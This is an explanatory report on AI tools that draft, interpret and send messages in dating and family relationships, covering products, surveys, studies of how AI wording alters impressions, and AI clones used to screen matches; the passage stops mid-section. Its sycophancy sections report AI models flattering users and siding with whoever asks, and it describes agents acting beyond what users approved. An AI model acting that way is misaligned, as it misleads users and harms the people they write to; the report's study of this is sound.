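# AI agents that communicate on a person's behalf in dating and personal relationships

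## What people delegate, and who is affected

People increasingly use AI to communicate in dating and personal relationships. A chatbot can suggest what to say to someone on a dating app, write the message, interpret the reply and, if its user allows it, carry on the conversation by itself. Other systems choose whom a person should meet and arrange the meeting. People also use the same chatbots for messages to partners, friends and relatives, though most specialised products are for dating.

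Suppose Ana has matched with Ben on a dating app, exchanged a few messages with him about food, and wants to invite him to dinner. Ana is the *user*, the person the AI works for. Ben is the *counterpart*, who receives the messages and may not know that an AI was involved. The *provider* is the company that supplies the AI. It may run the dating app, sell a separate texting app, or make a general chatbot such as ChatGPT. Ben's stake depends a good deal on how much of the invitation Ana delegates to the AI.

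### Four degrees of delegation

Ana may only want advice. She describes the situation to a chatbot, which suggests that she follow up on Ben's remark about ramen and propose a specific evening. She then writes the message herself, so Ben reads her words, much as he would if she had asked her sister for advice.

Ana may instead want a draft, so she pastes the conversation into a chatbot and asks it to write an invitation. Scientific American's *So You Fell for a Robot* describes specialised "wingman" apps, such as Rizz, Winggg and YourMove AI, that do the same job from a screenshot. Ana edits the draft or leaves it alone, then sends it herself. She has approved every word, but the wit may not be hers. When Ben replies that this week is a bit mad and asks if they could play it by ear, she can paste that in too and ask whether he is losing interest. The assistant then affects how she reads him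 as well as how she writes. Advice and drafting are hard to separate in practice, because a suggested opener becomes a draft when someone copies it word for word.

An autonomous agent goes further. Ana gives it access to her account and asks it to arrange dinner with Ben this week, but not on Thursday or anywhere expensive. The agent writes to him, reads his reply, proposes Friday instead and perhaps books the table. Ana approved the goal but none of the messages. She may find out afterwards that the agent told Ben she loves oysters, or agreed to a ten o'clock table across town. Ben believes he has been talking to Ana. MoltMatch, a dating site where AI agents act for their owners, is at this end of the range.

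Finally, Ben may also have an agent. The two agents compare calendars and tastes, or they act out a first conversation as AI clones, which are language models set up to imitate particular people. Volar, a dating app that closed in 2024, had users' clones flirt with each other before the people met. Ana and Ben hear only the outcome. If the agents decide that Ana and Ben would not get on, neither person learns that a dinner was possible, so a mistake is very hard for either of them to notice.

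The same language model could do all of this. A system good enough to draft Ana's invitation is usually good enough to send it, but she has not given it access to her account. The degrees therefore reflect how much the person still checks, more than how capable the software is.

### From Cyrano to a definition

The standard comparison is with Edmond Rostand's 1897 play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which the eloquent Cyrano supplies the words that the handsome Christian uses to court Roxane. "Claude is the new Cyrano," the dating coach Carey Gaynes said in ABC News' *AI chatbots hit the dating scene, becoming the lovelorn's modern-day Cyrano* (2026), referring to Anthropic's chatbot. The comparison fits closely. Cyrano begins by drafting for Christian, but later, at the siege of Arras, he acts autonomously and beyond his instructions, writing to Roxane twice a day in Christian's name without telling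 him. He also loves Roxane, so he has his own interest in the correspondence. Roxane, the counterpart, falls in love with the person who wrote the letters and does not learn for years who he was.

Online dating turned writing for other people into a paid job. Ghostwriters sold profiles and opening lines, and some firms took over the conversation too. In 2018 the journalist Chloe Rose Stuart-Ulin described in Quartz her work as a "closer" for one of these firms, Virtual Dating Assistants. She wrote to matches under clients' names to get a phone number, and the matches did not know they were talking to someone else. People were delegating whole conversations and deceiving their matches before chatbots, which mainly made it cheap.

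*AI-Mediated Communication*, a 2020 paper by Jeff Hancock, Mor Naaman and Karen Levy, gave the field its usual term. It defines the term as communication between people in which a computational agent acts for one of them and alters, extends or produces messages to serve that person's aims. The definition includes simple tools, such as suggested email replies, but excludes companion chatbots, because a person talks to those for their own company and not to reach someone else. The paper also proposes classifying systems by, among other things, how much they change a message and how far they operate without supervision. Ana moves roughly along the second of these scales when she goes from a draft to an agent. Advice is a borderline case, since an AI that only tells her to mention ramen doesn't write or change the message itself.

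### What each party wants

Ana wants Ben to say yes, and she wants asking him to take less time and nerve. Marie Lansley, a 36-year-old in San Francisco who alternates between ChatGPT and Claude, told the Associated Press, in a report carried by ABC News, that she finds it hard to start conversations on dating apps, although she does so comfortably in person. But a user in her position also wants the dinner to go well, so she has a reason not to let the messages misrepresent her.

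Ben wants to find out from the messages what Ana is like and whether she is interested. People differ in how much they think an AI's help spoils this. In Associated Press interviews, Mason Naung, a 25-year-old student, said he could see the use of AI for icebreakers but would take it as a "small red flag" if it went on after that. Clara Sullivan, 22, said she would not reply to someone she knew was sending her AI-written messages. A few interviews cannot show how common each view is, but they do show that Ana cannot safely assume Ben shares hers.

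The provider wants revenue, and the source varies by business. A dating platform has both Ana and Ben as customers and depends on their continued attention and subscriptions. "When you open an app, they want you to keep swiping," Kathryn Coduto, who researches dating apps at Boston University, told Fortune (2026). Total revenue in the global dating app market fell in 2025 for the first time, according to Marketplace's *How dating apps hope to win users back* (2026). Bumble (2026) reported 3.2 million paying users for the second quarter of 2026, 16.4% fewer than a year earlier, and IBTimes UK's *Tinder's Answer to Dating App Burnout* (2026) describes several quarters of falling subscriber numbers at Match Group, which owns Tinder and Hinge. The platforms are using AI features, among other measures, to try to win people back.

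The maker of a general chatbot is in a different position because its customer is Ana, not Ben. If she drafts the invitation with ChatGPT, Ben has no relationship with OpenAI and no obvious place to complain. OpenAI and Google evidently want customers like Ana, since ChatGPT and Gemini both have TikTok accounts that advertise their relationship advice.

### What the products do in late 2026

The large dating companies mostly don't write messages on a user's behalf. Hinge comes closest with its Convo Starters feature, which shows up to three tips when a user taps to like a photo or written answer on a profile. For a photo taken in a pasta restaurant, Hinge's *What are Convo Starters* gives "Swap pasta recipes" as an example. The user writes the message, as Hinge (2025) deliberately rules out wording that people could copy and paste. In early testing, 35% of daters said the feature made them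 more confident about reaching out. Hinge also reports, from its own data, that a like with a comment leads to a date twice as often as one without. This correlation doesn't show that a comment prompted by software will do as well, because people may save their comments for the profiles where they already have the best chance.

Tinder's Chemistry helps with an earlier step, choosing whom to write to. It recommends profiles based on the user's own profile, answers to questions and, with permission, photos. Tinder's help page, *Chemistry*, mentions no feature that writes messages. Grindr's Edge, an expensive subscription tier, combines daily recommendations with two features closer to conversation: a recap of past chats worth resuming, and extra context about other people's profiles. Grindr's chief product officer promised in *Testing EDGE, our first full-powered gAI™️ subscription* (Balance,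 2026) that this context would help users "message smarter". This is also advice, although a recap of a user's chats has to draw on what the other person wrote as well.

Bumble's assistant, Bee, asks users about their values and what they want from a relationship, then looks for a match. When it finds one, it notifies both people and summarises why they might suit each other. The Next Web (2026) reports that the two then handle the conversation themselves. Whitney Wolfe Herd, Bumble's founder and chief executive, had earlier suggested that people could have personal bots that flirt with other people's bots, according to Begeek's *L'IA transforme le dating, mais ne séduit pas tout le monde* (2026). By May 2026, she was saying that the app would not encourage AI-generated messages, according to Axios' *Bumble plans a reset to lure Gen Z back* (2026).

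People delegate more than this to the new AI matchmakers, which do away with much of the correspondence between matches. At Amata, two people who accept the AI's pairing each buy a "date token" and the app plans the details, according to Axios' *AI wants to be your wingman*. A spokesperson put the number of first dates at about 2,000 a month. Known has no profiles and no in-app chat between users. Lansley also tried Known. She talked to an AI voice for about 15 minutes and weeks later received a match with a written explanation of why the two might be compatible, South China Morning Post's *No more swiping?* (2026) reports. The man was not her type, and she was not keen to pay the fee to meet him. Press coverage of Known relies heavily on her experience, which the Associated Press, Axios and the German agency dpa all used to tell its story. Users of a third service, Joey AI, start with a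 phone call to the AI, which later introduces people by text and remains available for advice as they date.

These matchmakers don't quite fit any of the four degrees. If Ana and Ben met through Known, the software would handle some of what she would otherwise have had to write, as an autonomous agent does. But it would be working for both of them, and both would know it was an AI and would have agreed to the meeting, so Ben would be in a much better position than if Ana's private agent had been writing to him in her name.

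| Product | Degree reached | Where and on what terms |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge Convo Starters | Advice | US and UK; optional |
| Tinder Chemistry | None: selects profiles | iPhone users in some markets; optional |
| Grindr Edge | Advice, besides selecting profiles | Worldwide since November 2026; paid tier |
| Bumble Bee | None: selects and introduces | Pilot for invited members in New York, as of June 2026 |
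| Amata (Axios) | Arranges the date for both sides | New York company; $20 token |
| Known (Axios) | Proposes the date to both sides | San Francisco company; $15 to meet |

The table omits drafting, although the Associated Press describes drafting messages and interpreting the replies as the most common way people use AI for dating. They do it with general chatbots and wingman apps, outside the platforms where they met. Hinge can decline to write Ana's invitation, but she can get one from ChatGPT and paste it in. The limits that dating companies place on their own AI tools therefore protect Ben less than he might expect from their help pages.

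### How many people do this

The best-known usage figure comes from a 2025 survey by Match, which sells dating subscriptions, and researchers at the Kinsey Institute, which studies sex and relationships. Scientific American reports that 26% of US singles in the survey said they use AI to enhance their dating lives, up 333% from the year before, which implies a starting point of about 6%. The share is probably higher now. "Enhance" could mean anything from asking a chatbot to choose between two photos to letting it write every message, so 26% is an upper limit on the share of those singles who use AI to draft messages.

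In a 2025 survey by Norton, which sells security software, six in ten dating app users believed they had encountered at least one conversation written by AI. Such beliefs are a weak measure of how often this happens. In a 2024 experiment cited by Scientific American, people judging whether a human or an AI had written a snippet of news text were right about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of Norton's respondents will have mistaken human messages for AI, and others will have failed to notice messages that AI wrote. Time put Rizz, one of the specialised apps, at roughly 1.5 million monthly active users.

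Newer surveys have asked about attitudes to AI in dating. Match Group polled 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 39 and found, according to Begeek, that 47% of singles took a negative view of AI in romance, while 64% of respondents thought it could be somewhat useful in their love lives. If both percentages refer to the same people, at least one in ten hold both views. The two views are compatible, since respondents were warmer towards help with photos, profiles and faltering conversations than towards anything that replaced the relationship itself. Demand is limited even for the mildest help. Fortune (2025) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence surveyed 1,000 dating app users, and nearly half said they had no trouble making a profile without AI.

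### Breakups, apologies and family

People can also use general chatbots to write to family members. The Match, Norton and Bloomberg surveys asked about dating, so they don't measure how often this happens. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey that asked about relationships more broadly, half of US adults said AI would worsen people's ability to form meaningful ones. They were making a prediction about society, and may have had no experience with AI-written messages.

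The interests of user and counterpart align more in some of these cases than in others. Dani Cohen, a 27-year-old business owner in San Diego, told the Associated Press that she would much rather get an AI-written farewell from someone she had been on a few dates with than hear nothing more. Such a message may serve both people, since the sender gets through an awkward task and the recipient gets an answer. An apology is harder to delegate because the recipient usually wants some sign that the sender has thought about what happened, and a chatbot can produce a good apology before the sender has done so. Relatives also have a longer history with the sender. Ana's sister can compare a new message with twenty years of earlier ones, and will still be her sister if something seems off, whereas Ben has only a handful of messages to compare and can unmatch Ana.

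## How AI drafts messages and interprets replies

When Ana asks a chatbot to write her invitation to Ben, she gives it some material and it produces drafts within seconds. She picks one, perhaps edits it, and may later paste in Ben's reply and start again. The message can drift from what she meant at any of these steps, usually without anything looking wrong.

### From screenshot to sent message

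Ana first decides what to show the model. She might upload a screenshot of the chat, add Ben's profile, or just type that he seems nice and she would like to ask him out. The model has little other information, with no record of the voice note in which Ben laughed at her joke or of her dislike of loud restaurants. Jules White, who directs an initiative on learning and generative AI at Vanderbilt University, says in ABC News' *AI chatbots are helping people talk with dating partners* (2026) that many people give chatbots "way too little" information and expect them to read minds. White suggests telling the chatbot to ask questions, one at a time, until it has enough.

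The draft also depends on what the model infers about Ben. A language model continues text in ways its training makes likely, so if the chat contains little about Ben, the draft will tend to suit a typical man on a dating app. If Ben wrote that his job "could be worse", he may have been joking or complaining. A sympathetic reply fits only if he was complaining, and Ana may not notice that the draft relies on that interpretation.

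The model writes each draft one small piece at a time, choosing each piece partly at random from the likely continuations. That is why Ana gets a different message when she asks again, and an app can offer her several at once. But all the drafts come from the same model and the same few facts, so they can all contain the same mistake.

Suppose Ana types her own version first: "ramen friday? theres a place by the canal i keep walking past and never go in. bit nervous asking so just say if its a no". She asks the chatbot to improve it and gets this: "I've been thinking about our ramen chat, and I know the perfect spot by the canal! Are you free Friday at 7? I'd love to continue this in person." The new version is tidier and easier to answer, but it falsely implies that Ana has been inside the place. If Ben asks what she usually orders there, she will have to bluff or explain. The chatbot also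 removed her nervousness and the easy way out she offered Ben, and added a time she never chose.

Ana can catch all of this because she reads the draft before sending it, but people often accept drafts with little or no editing. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked British adults to edit AI-written paragraphs until the text reflected their own views on a political question. They changed only 23% of the paragraphs, and most of those changes were small. Regenerating a draft is easier than editing it, but Ana then chooses the message that sounds best, which may not be the one closest to what she meant.

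For *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text*, Wang and Luppi (2026) collected 131 public posts, videos and articles about AI in romantic communication. They searched for phrases such as "boyfriend using AI to text me", so the collection shows how people use AI this way but not how many do. Users most often described the chatbot as a translator. They knew they were sorry, for instance, but every apology they wrote sounded defensive. Several asked ChatGPT whether their wording was too cold or harsh. One person couldn't tell whether they were angry or hurt until the chatbot asked a question that helped. In a case like that, what the user wants to say may come partly from the AI. If the chatbot first suggests "hurt", the user may settle on that, with no earlier answer of their own to compare it with.

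### Feeding the reply back in

Ana pastes Ben's reply about playing it by ear into a chatbot and asks what he means. He may be busy, or he may be backing out politely. The model has no better evidence than Ana does, and probably less, since she remembers how quickly he usually replies. It can still help by listing interpretations she had not considered. One user in Wang and Luppi's collection said that discussing a message with the chatbot before answering was calming. Pasting in the reply also shares Ben's words with a company he did not choose.

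Problems can start when the chatbot's interpretation of one message shapes the next draft. If it suggests that Ben is losing interest, Ana may ask for a cooler reply. Ben, who really was busy, may then conclude that she has lost interest, and neither would find out why the conversation ended. In the ABC News report, AI investor Matt Shumer advises people to ask the chatbot for help thinking about how the other person sees things, and to tell it not to give them the answer. Ana would then interpret Ben's messages herself, but she would lose some of the convenience she wanted from the chatbot.

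A slower drift also occurs over several rounds, because by then the chatbot has written much of the text under Ana's name in the screenshot. A model that tries to match her style will then be matching its own earlier drafts. Ben's replies have changed too, because he has been answering messages that are more confident and polished than the one Ana typed about the canal.

### What AI wording does to the sender's image

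Researchers studied these effects before chatbots wrote whole messages. Jess Hohenstein and colleagues' *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (2023) reports two randomised experiments on smart replies, the short ready-made answers that a user can send with a tap. In the first, 219 pairs of people discussed a policy question by text. Either both people in a pair, only one, or neither could use smart replies, which made up about one in seven messages. Smart replies sped up the conversation and made its language more positive, and people rated partners who used them as closer and more cooperative. But people gave lower ratings to partners they suspected of using them. The second experiment varied the tone of the suggestions, and the emotional tone of the conversations shifted with it.

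A smart reply is only a few words long, and the person still writes most of the conversation. A modern drafting assistant can replace the entire message, so the study by Röttger and colleagues is a better guide to its effects. In the main experiment, 1,501 UK adults each wrote paragraphs of at least 100 words on three political propositions. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced another version of each paragraph for the writer to edit. About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI had written some of them. The main analysis excluded AI versions when the writer preferred the original, so it covers text that people would plausibly have used.

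AI assistance changed readers' impressions of the writer on all 29 measures. On scales from 0 to 100, it made writers seem 7.8 points more confident, 9.6 points more optimistic, 4.5 points friendlier and 3.7 points less angry. It also roughly quadrupled the odds that readers took the writer for a native English speaker. On most measures, the differences between writers shrank. People whose own paragraphs had seemed unconfident gained about 18 points of apparent confidence, while those who already seemed confident gained fewer than three. Wang and Luppi quote a post by someone who had received AI-assisted messages and similarly noticed that "all those long, emotional messages started to sound identical".

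Readers' impressions changed less when the writer gave the model more to work with. They moved by an average of 10.5 points across the 20 scaled measures when the model received only a number showing how strongly the writer agreed, and by 4.8 points when it rewrote a paragraph the writer had already finished. Ana would therefore probably do better to paste in her clumsy message about the canal than to ask for an invitation from scratch, though the rewrite will still change how she comes across.

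Writers who saw a warning that AI tends to make opinions look more extreme edited no more often and preferred the AI text as much as before. Instructing the model to preserve the writer's stance made no significant difference either. Generating several drafts and using specially trained models to select the one closest to the writer's own position cut the exaggeration by about half, but the share of writers who preferred the AI version fell from 59% to 49%. Readers tended to see confident, clear writers as more extreme, so reducing the extremity also removed some of the confidence and clarity that writers liked. Ana may face a similar trade-off if a draft that makes her sound more confident also makes her sound keener than she is.

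The changed impression also led readers to trust writers with more money. In a further experiment, 802 readers each had 20p and could pass some of it to a paragraph's writer, who would receive three times the amount and could return a share. Readers passed on about 1.6p more when AI had written the paragraph. The increase was 2.5p for the paragraphs in which AI had most distorted readers' impression of the writer and 0.6p for those in which it had distorted it least.

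None of these readers was choosing a partner, and the effects could be stronger or weaker in a private message than in a political paragraph. A private message is much shorter, and its writer cares who reads it and may check it more carefully than someone writing about a randomly assigned policy. Ben also has Ana's photos and earlier messages, so a change in her apparent education or background should matter less to him. The shift towards a smoother, friendlier tone seems more likely to occur in private messages too, because Wang and Luppi found people describing it in romantic messages. The models in the main experiment also date from mid-2025. Ben is going to meet Ana, whereas the readers never met the writers. Logan Ury, Hinge's director of relationship science, advises against copying and pasting chatbot messages because the person who turns up on the date should be the one the match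 has been talking to.

### A quarrel told from one side

So far Ana has wanted the chatbot's help to reach Ben, but in a quarrel she may also want it to tell her that she is right. Suppose her sister is angry with her for leaving a birthday dinner early. Ana tells the chatbot that she had work the next morning and that her sister always makes a scene, but not that she arrived an hour late. The chatbot can't take her lateness into account, and neither could a friend who heard only her account. But a friend may know the sister, or think to ask what time Ana got there.

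Chatbots add a second problem called *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with or flatter users even when they are wrong. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from eight models with human answers to the same requests for personal advice. The models accepted the user's framing of the situation in 90% of their answers, and the humans did so in 60%. If Ana asks how to handle a sister who always makes a scene, the advice will usually assume that the sister does. An apology drafted on that assumption may be polite but fail to address what the sister is angry about.

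In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) tested what happens when both parties to a conflict consult the same model. They took 1,000 disputes from a Reddit forum where readers vote on who is at fault, and paired each post with a version from the other person's point of view. In one pair, a 15-year-old was angry that their mother had gone out for drinks without making dinner, and the mother asked whether she was wrong to take a much-needed night out with colleagues. A model that answered "not at fault" to both had sided with whoever was asking.

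| Model | Cleared both sides in the consumer app | Cleared both sides through developer access |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43% | 82% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 45% | 20% |

Researchers usually test models through developer interfaces, but Ana would use the app. For three of the four models, the usual method would have understated the problem she faces. One possible reason is that companies give their apps extra instructions to be warm and supportive, although Klem and Peters could not test this. They collected the app data in April and May 2026, and OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model partway through, so the exact rates will have changed since. The models also had to give only a verdict, whereas in ordinary use they could hedge or ask a question.

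These figures don't show whether a model clears both people because it favours whoever is asking or because each account leaves out what would count against the person giving it. More information should help with the second cause. Liesel Sharabi, who directs a laboratory on relationships and technology at Arizona State University, recommends in the ABC News report giving the chatbot as much information as possible from both sides, but warns that this does not cure sycophancy. Changing the grammar of the question probably won't cure it either. In *Sweet Talkers*, Choi, Hao and colleagues (2026) found no consistent difference between statements, questions and commands in requests for romantic advice. Wording that presumed the user was right had more influence. Their evidence is fairly weak because the automated scores often disagreed with human raters on whether a model had accepted the user's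 framing.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 2,405 people in total, on how an AI's agreement affects what people are willing to do about a quarrel. In two of them, participants imagined being the person whom Reddit users had blamed in a dispute, then read a reply that either took their side or told them they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that the researchers had set to agree or disagree. Participants who met with agreement were less willing than the others to apologise, take the first step or change their own behaviour. Their willingness was 28% and 21% lower in the two experiments with imagined disputes and 10% lower (about half a point on a seven-point scale) in the one with real conflicts. People whose chatbot agreed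 with them in that experiment also judged themselves about 25% more in the right.

Some participants also wrote a letter to the other person. They apologised or admitted fault in 75% of the letters written after an AI had disagreed with them, compared with 50% of those written after it had agreed. This analysis was exploratory, but it is the closest to drafting a message after a fight. The other results measure what people said they were willing to do, and the researchers did not follow up to see who apologised.

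Cheng, Lee and colleagues compared an agreeing AI with a disapproving one, so part of the gap may come from disapproval prompting people to apologise. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one. In that experiment, which had 1,099 participants, a single conversation with the sycophantic AI did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The two results may be compatible, because Cheng, Lee and colleagues also found that people often took neutral replies as agreement. If so, a chatbot that declines to take sides will not do much to make Ana reconsider the birthday dinner. It would have to raise her sister's side of the story, which the sycophantic replies analysed by Cheng, Lee and colleagues did less often than the critical ones.

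Repeated use of a sycophantic AI may also make people less satisfied with their real-life social interactions. Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people, some of whom discussed personal matters with a sycophantic AI every other day. By the end, these people rated their satisfaction with those interactions at 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 among people who had used a neutral AI. They spent no less time with others. The difference in satisfaction was small, and it arose because the AI had come close to making them feel as well understood as the people in their lives did.

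There is also evidence that AI advice usually improves judgement. In experiments reported in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), talking to an AI made people's answers more accurate when a correct answer existed, and made their choices more similar on average. Making the model more sycophantic weakened this convergence but did not reverse it. According to the paper, conflicts may be an exception. Family quarrels seem likely to be one, because they seldom have a correct answer and the AI has only what one participant chose to report.

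### People who struggle with wording

Ana can write to Ben without help, even if she finds it awkward. Some people would write much more slowly without help, or not at all. In *"The less I type, the better"* (2023), Stephanie Valencia and colleagues worked with 12 people who communicate through speech-generating or similar devices, which can make composing a sentence slow. The participants tried a language model that expanded short replies and drafted requests for them. They expected it to save time and physical and mental effort, but wanted the phrases to reflect their own style. A person who relies on such a device for most conversations has more to lose from a generic voice than Ana does.

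Help with interpretation can matter as much as help with drafting. In JiWoong Jang and colleagues' *"It's the only thing I can trust"* (2024), 11 autistic adults took questions about social difficulties at work to a GPT-4 chatbot and, separately, to a person the researchers had disguised as a chatbot. They strongly preferred the GPT-4 chatbot, but a coach who supports autistic job-seekers thought some of its advice was questionable. The participants valued the chatbot's help, but their preference doesn't show whether following its advice would have gone well with their colleagues.

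Röttger and colleagues found that AI made writers much more likely to pass for native speakers and changed weaker writing the most. This could help people writing in a second language, since someone whose English makes them sound hesitant could come across as the confident person they are in their first language. But the experiment measured strangers' impressions and did not test whether second-language writers got on better with anyone as a result. Writers in the study also generally disliked the idea of AI altering their apparent background. A person who uses AI to correct grammar may still want a date to know, before the first phone call, that English is not their first language.

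The case that AI drafting helps people with social anxiety rests largely on users' own reports. Marie Lansley, the San Francisco dater, finds it hard to open conversations on apps, and another person calmed down by consulting a chatbot before replying. These accounts are believable, but they cover only the moment of writing. Treatment for social anxiety often has people face a feared situation in manageable steps, and sending a first message with an assistant's help could be one of them. But if the assistant writes every later message too, the person gets little practice before the date, when they will have to talk without it. A useful trial would follow people for some months to see whether they came to need the drafts less.

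The agreeableness that causes trouble in a quarrel can also help people. In *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of LGBTQ+ people who do and do not ask chatbots for personal advice, some participants found the answers "too pro-me", and one worried that a chatbot would never question a user's own behaviour. Others valued the validation, often because they had no comparable support from people. One transgender participant said it took a long time to find affirming material about identifying as a trans man, and that the search could turn up transphobia even within the LGBTQ community. Making a chatbot blunter with everyone might help Ana write her sister a better apology, but it could also deprive this participant of one of the few sources of support they had found.

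## How AI clones screen possible matches

In the examples so far, Ana has matched with Ben and wants help with what to say to him. AI clones act earlier, before she decides whom to meet. Whitney Wolfe Herd of Bumble suggested in May 2024 that a person's "dating concierge" could date other people's concierges, scan all of San Francisco and come back with three people worth meeting. This would save Ana hundreds of conversations, but its value depends on how well a conversation between two clones predicts what would happen between the two people.

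### From a profile to a ranked list

A screening system writes a description of each person, runs a conversation between two clones, has a model score the transcript, and ranks possible partners by score. *Love First, Know Later* (Shang, Yan and Liu, 2025) includes the prompts for one such system.

If Ana and Ben used the system, it would start from their profiles, which list facts such as age, gender, interests and what each wants in a partner. It would prompt a language model to turn each profile into a *persona*, a portrait of 300 to 500 words covering personality traits, life goals, dating preferences and conversational style. If Ana's profile didn't describe how she talks, the model would have to invent a conversational style for her. It might portray her as talkative and adventurous because she likes hiking, even though she is quiet with strangers.

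A second language model then plays both people at a speed-dating event, where the clones take turns for a set number of rounds. Each reply includes a private thought and the words the clone says aloud, but the other clone receives only the spoken words. Ana's clone can therefore stay polite to Ben's while losing interest, as Ana might.

An observer, also a language model, reads the two personas and the spoken lines. The researchers prompt it to act as a relationship psychologist and draw on three theories, one of which is that similar people attract each other. It rates the pair from 0 to 10, considering shared interests and values, the quality of the communication, signs of attraction and long-term potential. The researchers can also show it ten earlier pairs, five that matched and five that did not, to calibrate its ratings. In a related test on married couples, the models' assessments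 were too pessimistic without such examples, so a raw score means little by itself. The two clones can also rate the date, and one version of the system combines all three ratings using weights learned from past matches. The system then ranks possible matches from highest score to lowest.

Because the observer sees both personas, it could give two keen hikers a high score without using their conversation. Shang and colleagues compared their system with simpler statistical methods, but not with an observer that saw only the personas. This second comparison would show how much the simulated date adds.

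Ye, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CogniPair*, built more elaborate clones. Each has five modules, for emotion, memory, planning, social norms and goals, which process every message in parallel and compete to shape the reply. The design follows global workspace theory, an account of consciousness in which specialised brain processes compete to broadcast information to all the others. Personality scores affect how much weight each module gets, so a high neuroticism score gives more weight to the emotion module. After eight turns of conversation, the clones rate each other on six qualities, such as sincerity and ambition, and each decides whether to meet again. If both say yes, they count as a match. The modules are largely prompts to GPT-4o, and their psychological names don't show that a clone decides as its owner would.

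### How much of Ana the clone captures

A clone's quality is limited by the information it is built from. A questionnaire is the easiest way to collect that information, but a game can replace it. Ye and colleagues designed a game in which players choose between heading for mountains, a forest, a town or a beach, and the software adjusts its estimates of their personality after each choice. In a test with 45 people, the game's scores correlated at 0.82 with those from a standard personality test. The game may therefore be a good substitute for the standard test, but two people with the same personality scores can still be very different to spend time with.

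In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) made a clone of one member of their team from ten years of personal messages. The system searches the archive for relevant messages and adds them to the model's instructions. Twenty of the person's friends and colleagues chatted with two hidden participants, on topics such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper, and guessed which one was the real person. They chose the real person over the clone in 13 of 20 rounds, and the clone over a friend imitating the person in 7 of 10. With so few rounds, neither result differs reliably from guessing.

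This is impressive for a chat of up to ten minutes, but the topics were chosen to exclude shared memories. Sounding like Ana is also easier than reacting to Ben as she would. Wellyanto and colleagues describe earlier work in which training a model on someone's messages better captured their everyday style, while looking up old messages better captured their opinions and preferences, which probably matter more for screening.

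Across 19 studies, Peng and colleagues compared people's answers with those of their digital twins, each of which was given more than 500 of its owner's earlier answers. The results were discouraging, with a correlation of only 0.20 over 164 outcomes. The twins did modestly better than a model given no information about the individual. Among the faults Peng and colleagues identified was that a model can match the answers of a population without accurately predicting those of a particular person.

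*From Preference to Reciprocity* (2026) suggests what a clone may fall back on in that case. In its simulations, male agents' ratings of possible partners depended most on appearance, while female agents' ratings were more closely tied to housing, income and education. The study checked its agents against a statistical model of mate preferences, so reproducing a group pattern counted as accurate. But Ana's clone would be wrong to turn Ben down over his rented flat if Ana didn't care about that.

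### Tests on old speed dates

Both *Love First, Know Later* and *CogniPair* use records from speed-dating events that Columbia University researchers ran between 2002 and 2004. About 550 people described themselves and their preferences, then went on four-minute dates, which produced more than 8,300 records. After each date, both people decided whether they wanted to see each other again, and they matched if both did.

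Shang and colleagues report two measures of accuracy. F1 combines the share of predicted matches that were real with the share of real matches that the method found. AUC is the chance that a method gives a higher score to a randomly chosen pair that matched than to a randomly chosen pair that didn't, so 0.50 is no better than tossing a coin. These are the results when each method had only information from before the date:

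| Method | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Similarity of profiles | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Observer of the simulated date | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Observer and clones combined | 0.64 | 0.57 |

Logistic regression, a standard statistical method that needs no personas or conversation, did about as well as the observer. The F1 scores look better than the AUCs, but F1 depends heavily on how many of the tested pairs matched. In a sample with equal numbers of matches and non-matches, calling every pair a match would also give an F1 of 0.67. Shang and colleagues conclude that the simulated dates extract a meaningful signal. An AUC of 0.60 suggests a weak signal, but the questionnaires seem to have contained it already.

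Another test of the method used 170 married or divorced couples, whose clones reacted to crises such as a job offer in a distant city. The observer reached an AUC of 0.92, and logistic regression on the couples' survey answers reached 1.00. These answers covered trust, conflict and shared values within the marriage, so the task was closer to recognising a troubled relationship than to predicting how a relationship between strangers would turn out. The same limit applies to ENRICH, a test for couples that predicted break-ups with 80–90% accuracy. *Machine learning meets partner matching* (2019) points out that it only works properly for existing relationships.

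*CogniPair* reports a higher headline figure. Its clones predicted match decisions with 77.8% accuracy, compared with 69.1% for the best alternative. However, it compared them only with other ways of arranging language models, not with a plain regression. High accuracy is also easier to achieve when matches are rare. Only about one date in six in the Columbia data ended in a match, so a program that predicted no match for every pair would be right more than 80% of the time.

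A breakdown in the appendix shows that accuracy was 58.9% when the system used only the preferences recorded before the event, and 77.8% when it used preferences from all the time points in the data. If the later preferences are people's own answers, a dating service could not have them when it decides whom to introduce.

Ye and colleagues also showed 20 people recordings of their own clones on simulated dates. The participants rated how faithfully the clones behaved like them at 5.6 out of 7 and agreed with 74% of the clones' choices. Nobody watched a stranger's clone for comparison, and many people might see a pleasant, sensible clone as a fair likeness of themselves.

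The tests concern real mutual interest, since they measure how well software recovers decisions that people at a bar in New York made more than twenty years ago about whether to meet again. But nobody has met anyone because of the scores. To find out whether screening would work for Ana, researchers could introduce some pairs with high clone scores and others at random, without telling anyone which was which, and ask them after the date whether they want to meet again.

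### Popular or compatible?

A program that predicts who will like whom slightly better than chance may not be detecting compatibility. Ana may like Ben because she likes most people, because most people like him, or because something about him appeals to her in particular. Each person in the Columbia data went on many dates, so a program could beat chance just by identifying who was popular and who liked most of their dates.

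*Is Romantic Desire Predictable?* (Joel, Eastwick and Finkel, 2017) separated these possibilities. In two speed-dating studies, 350 students answered questions about more than 100 traits and preferences, including personality, values and what they wanted in a partner. Each then had about 12 four-minute dates and rated their desire for every person they met. The researchers used random forests, a machine-learning method that can find complicated combinations of answers without anyone specifying them in advance.

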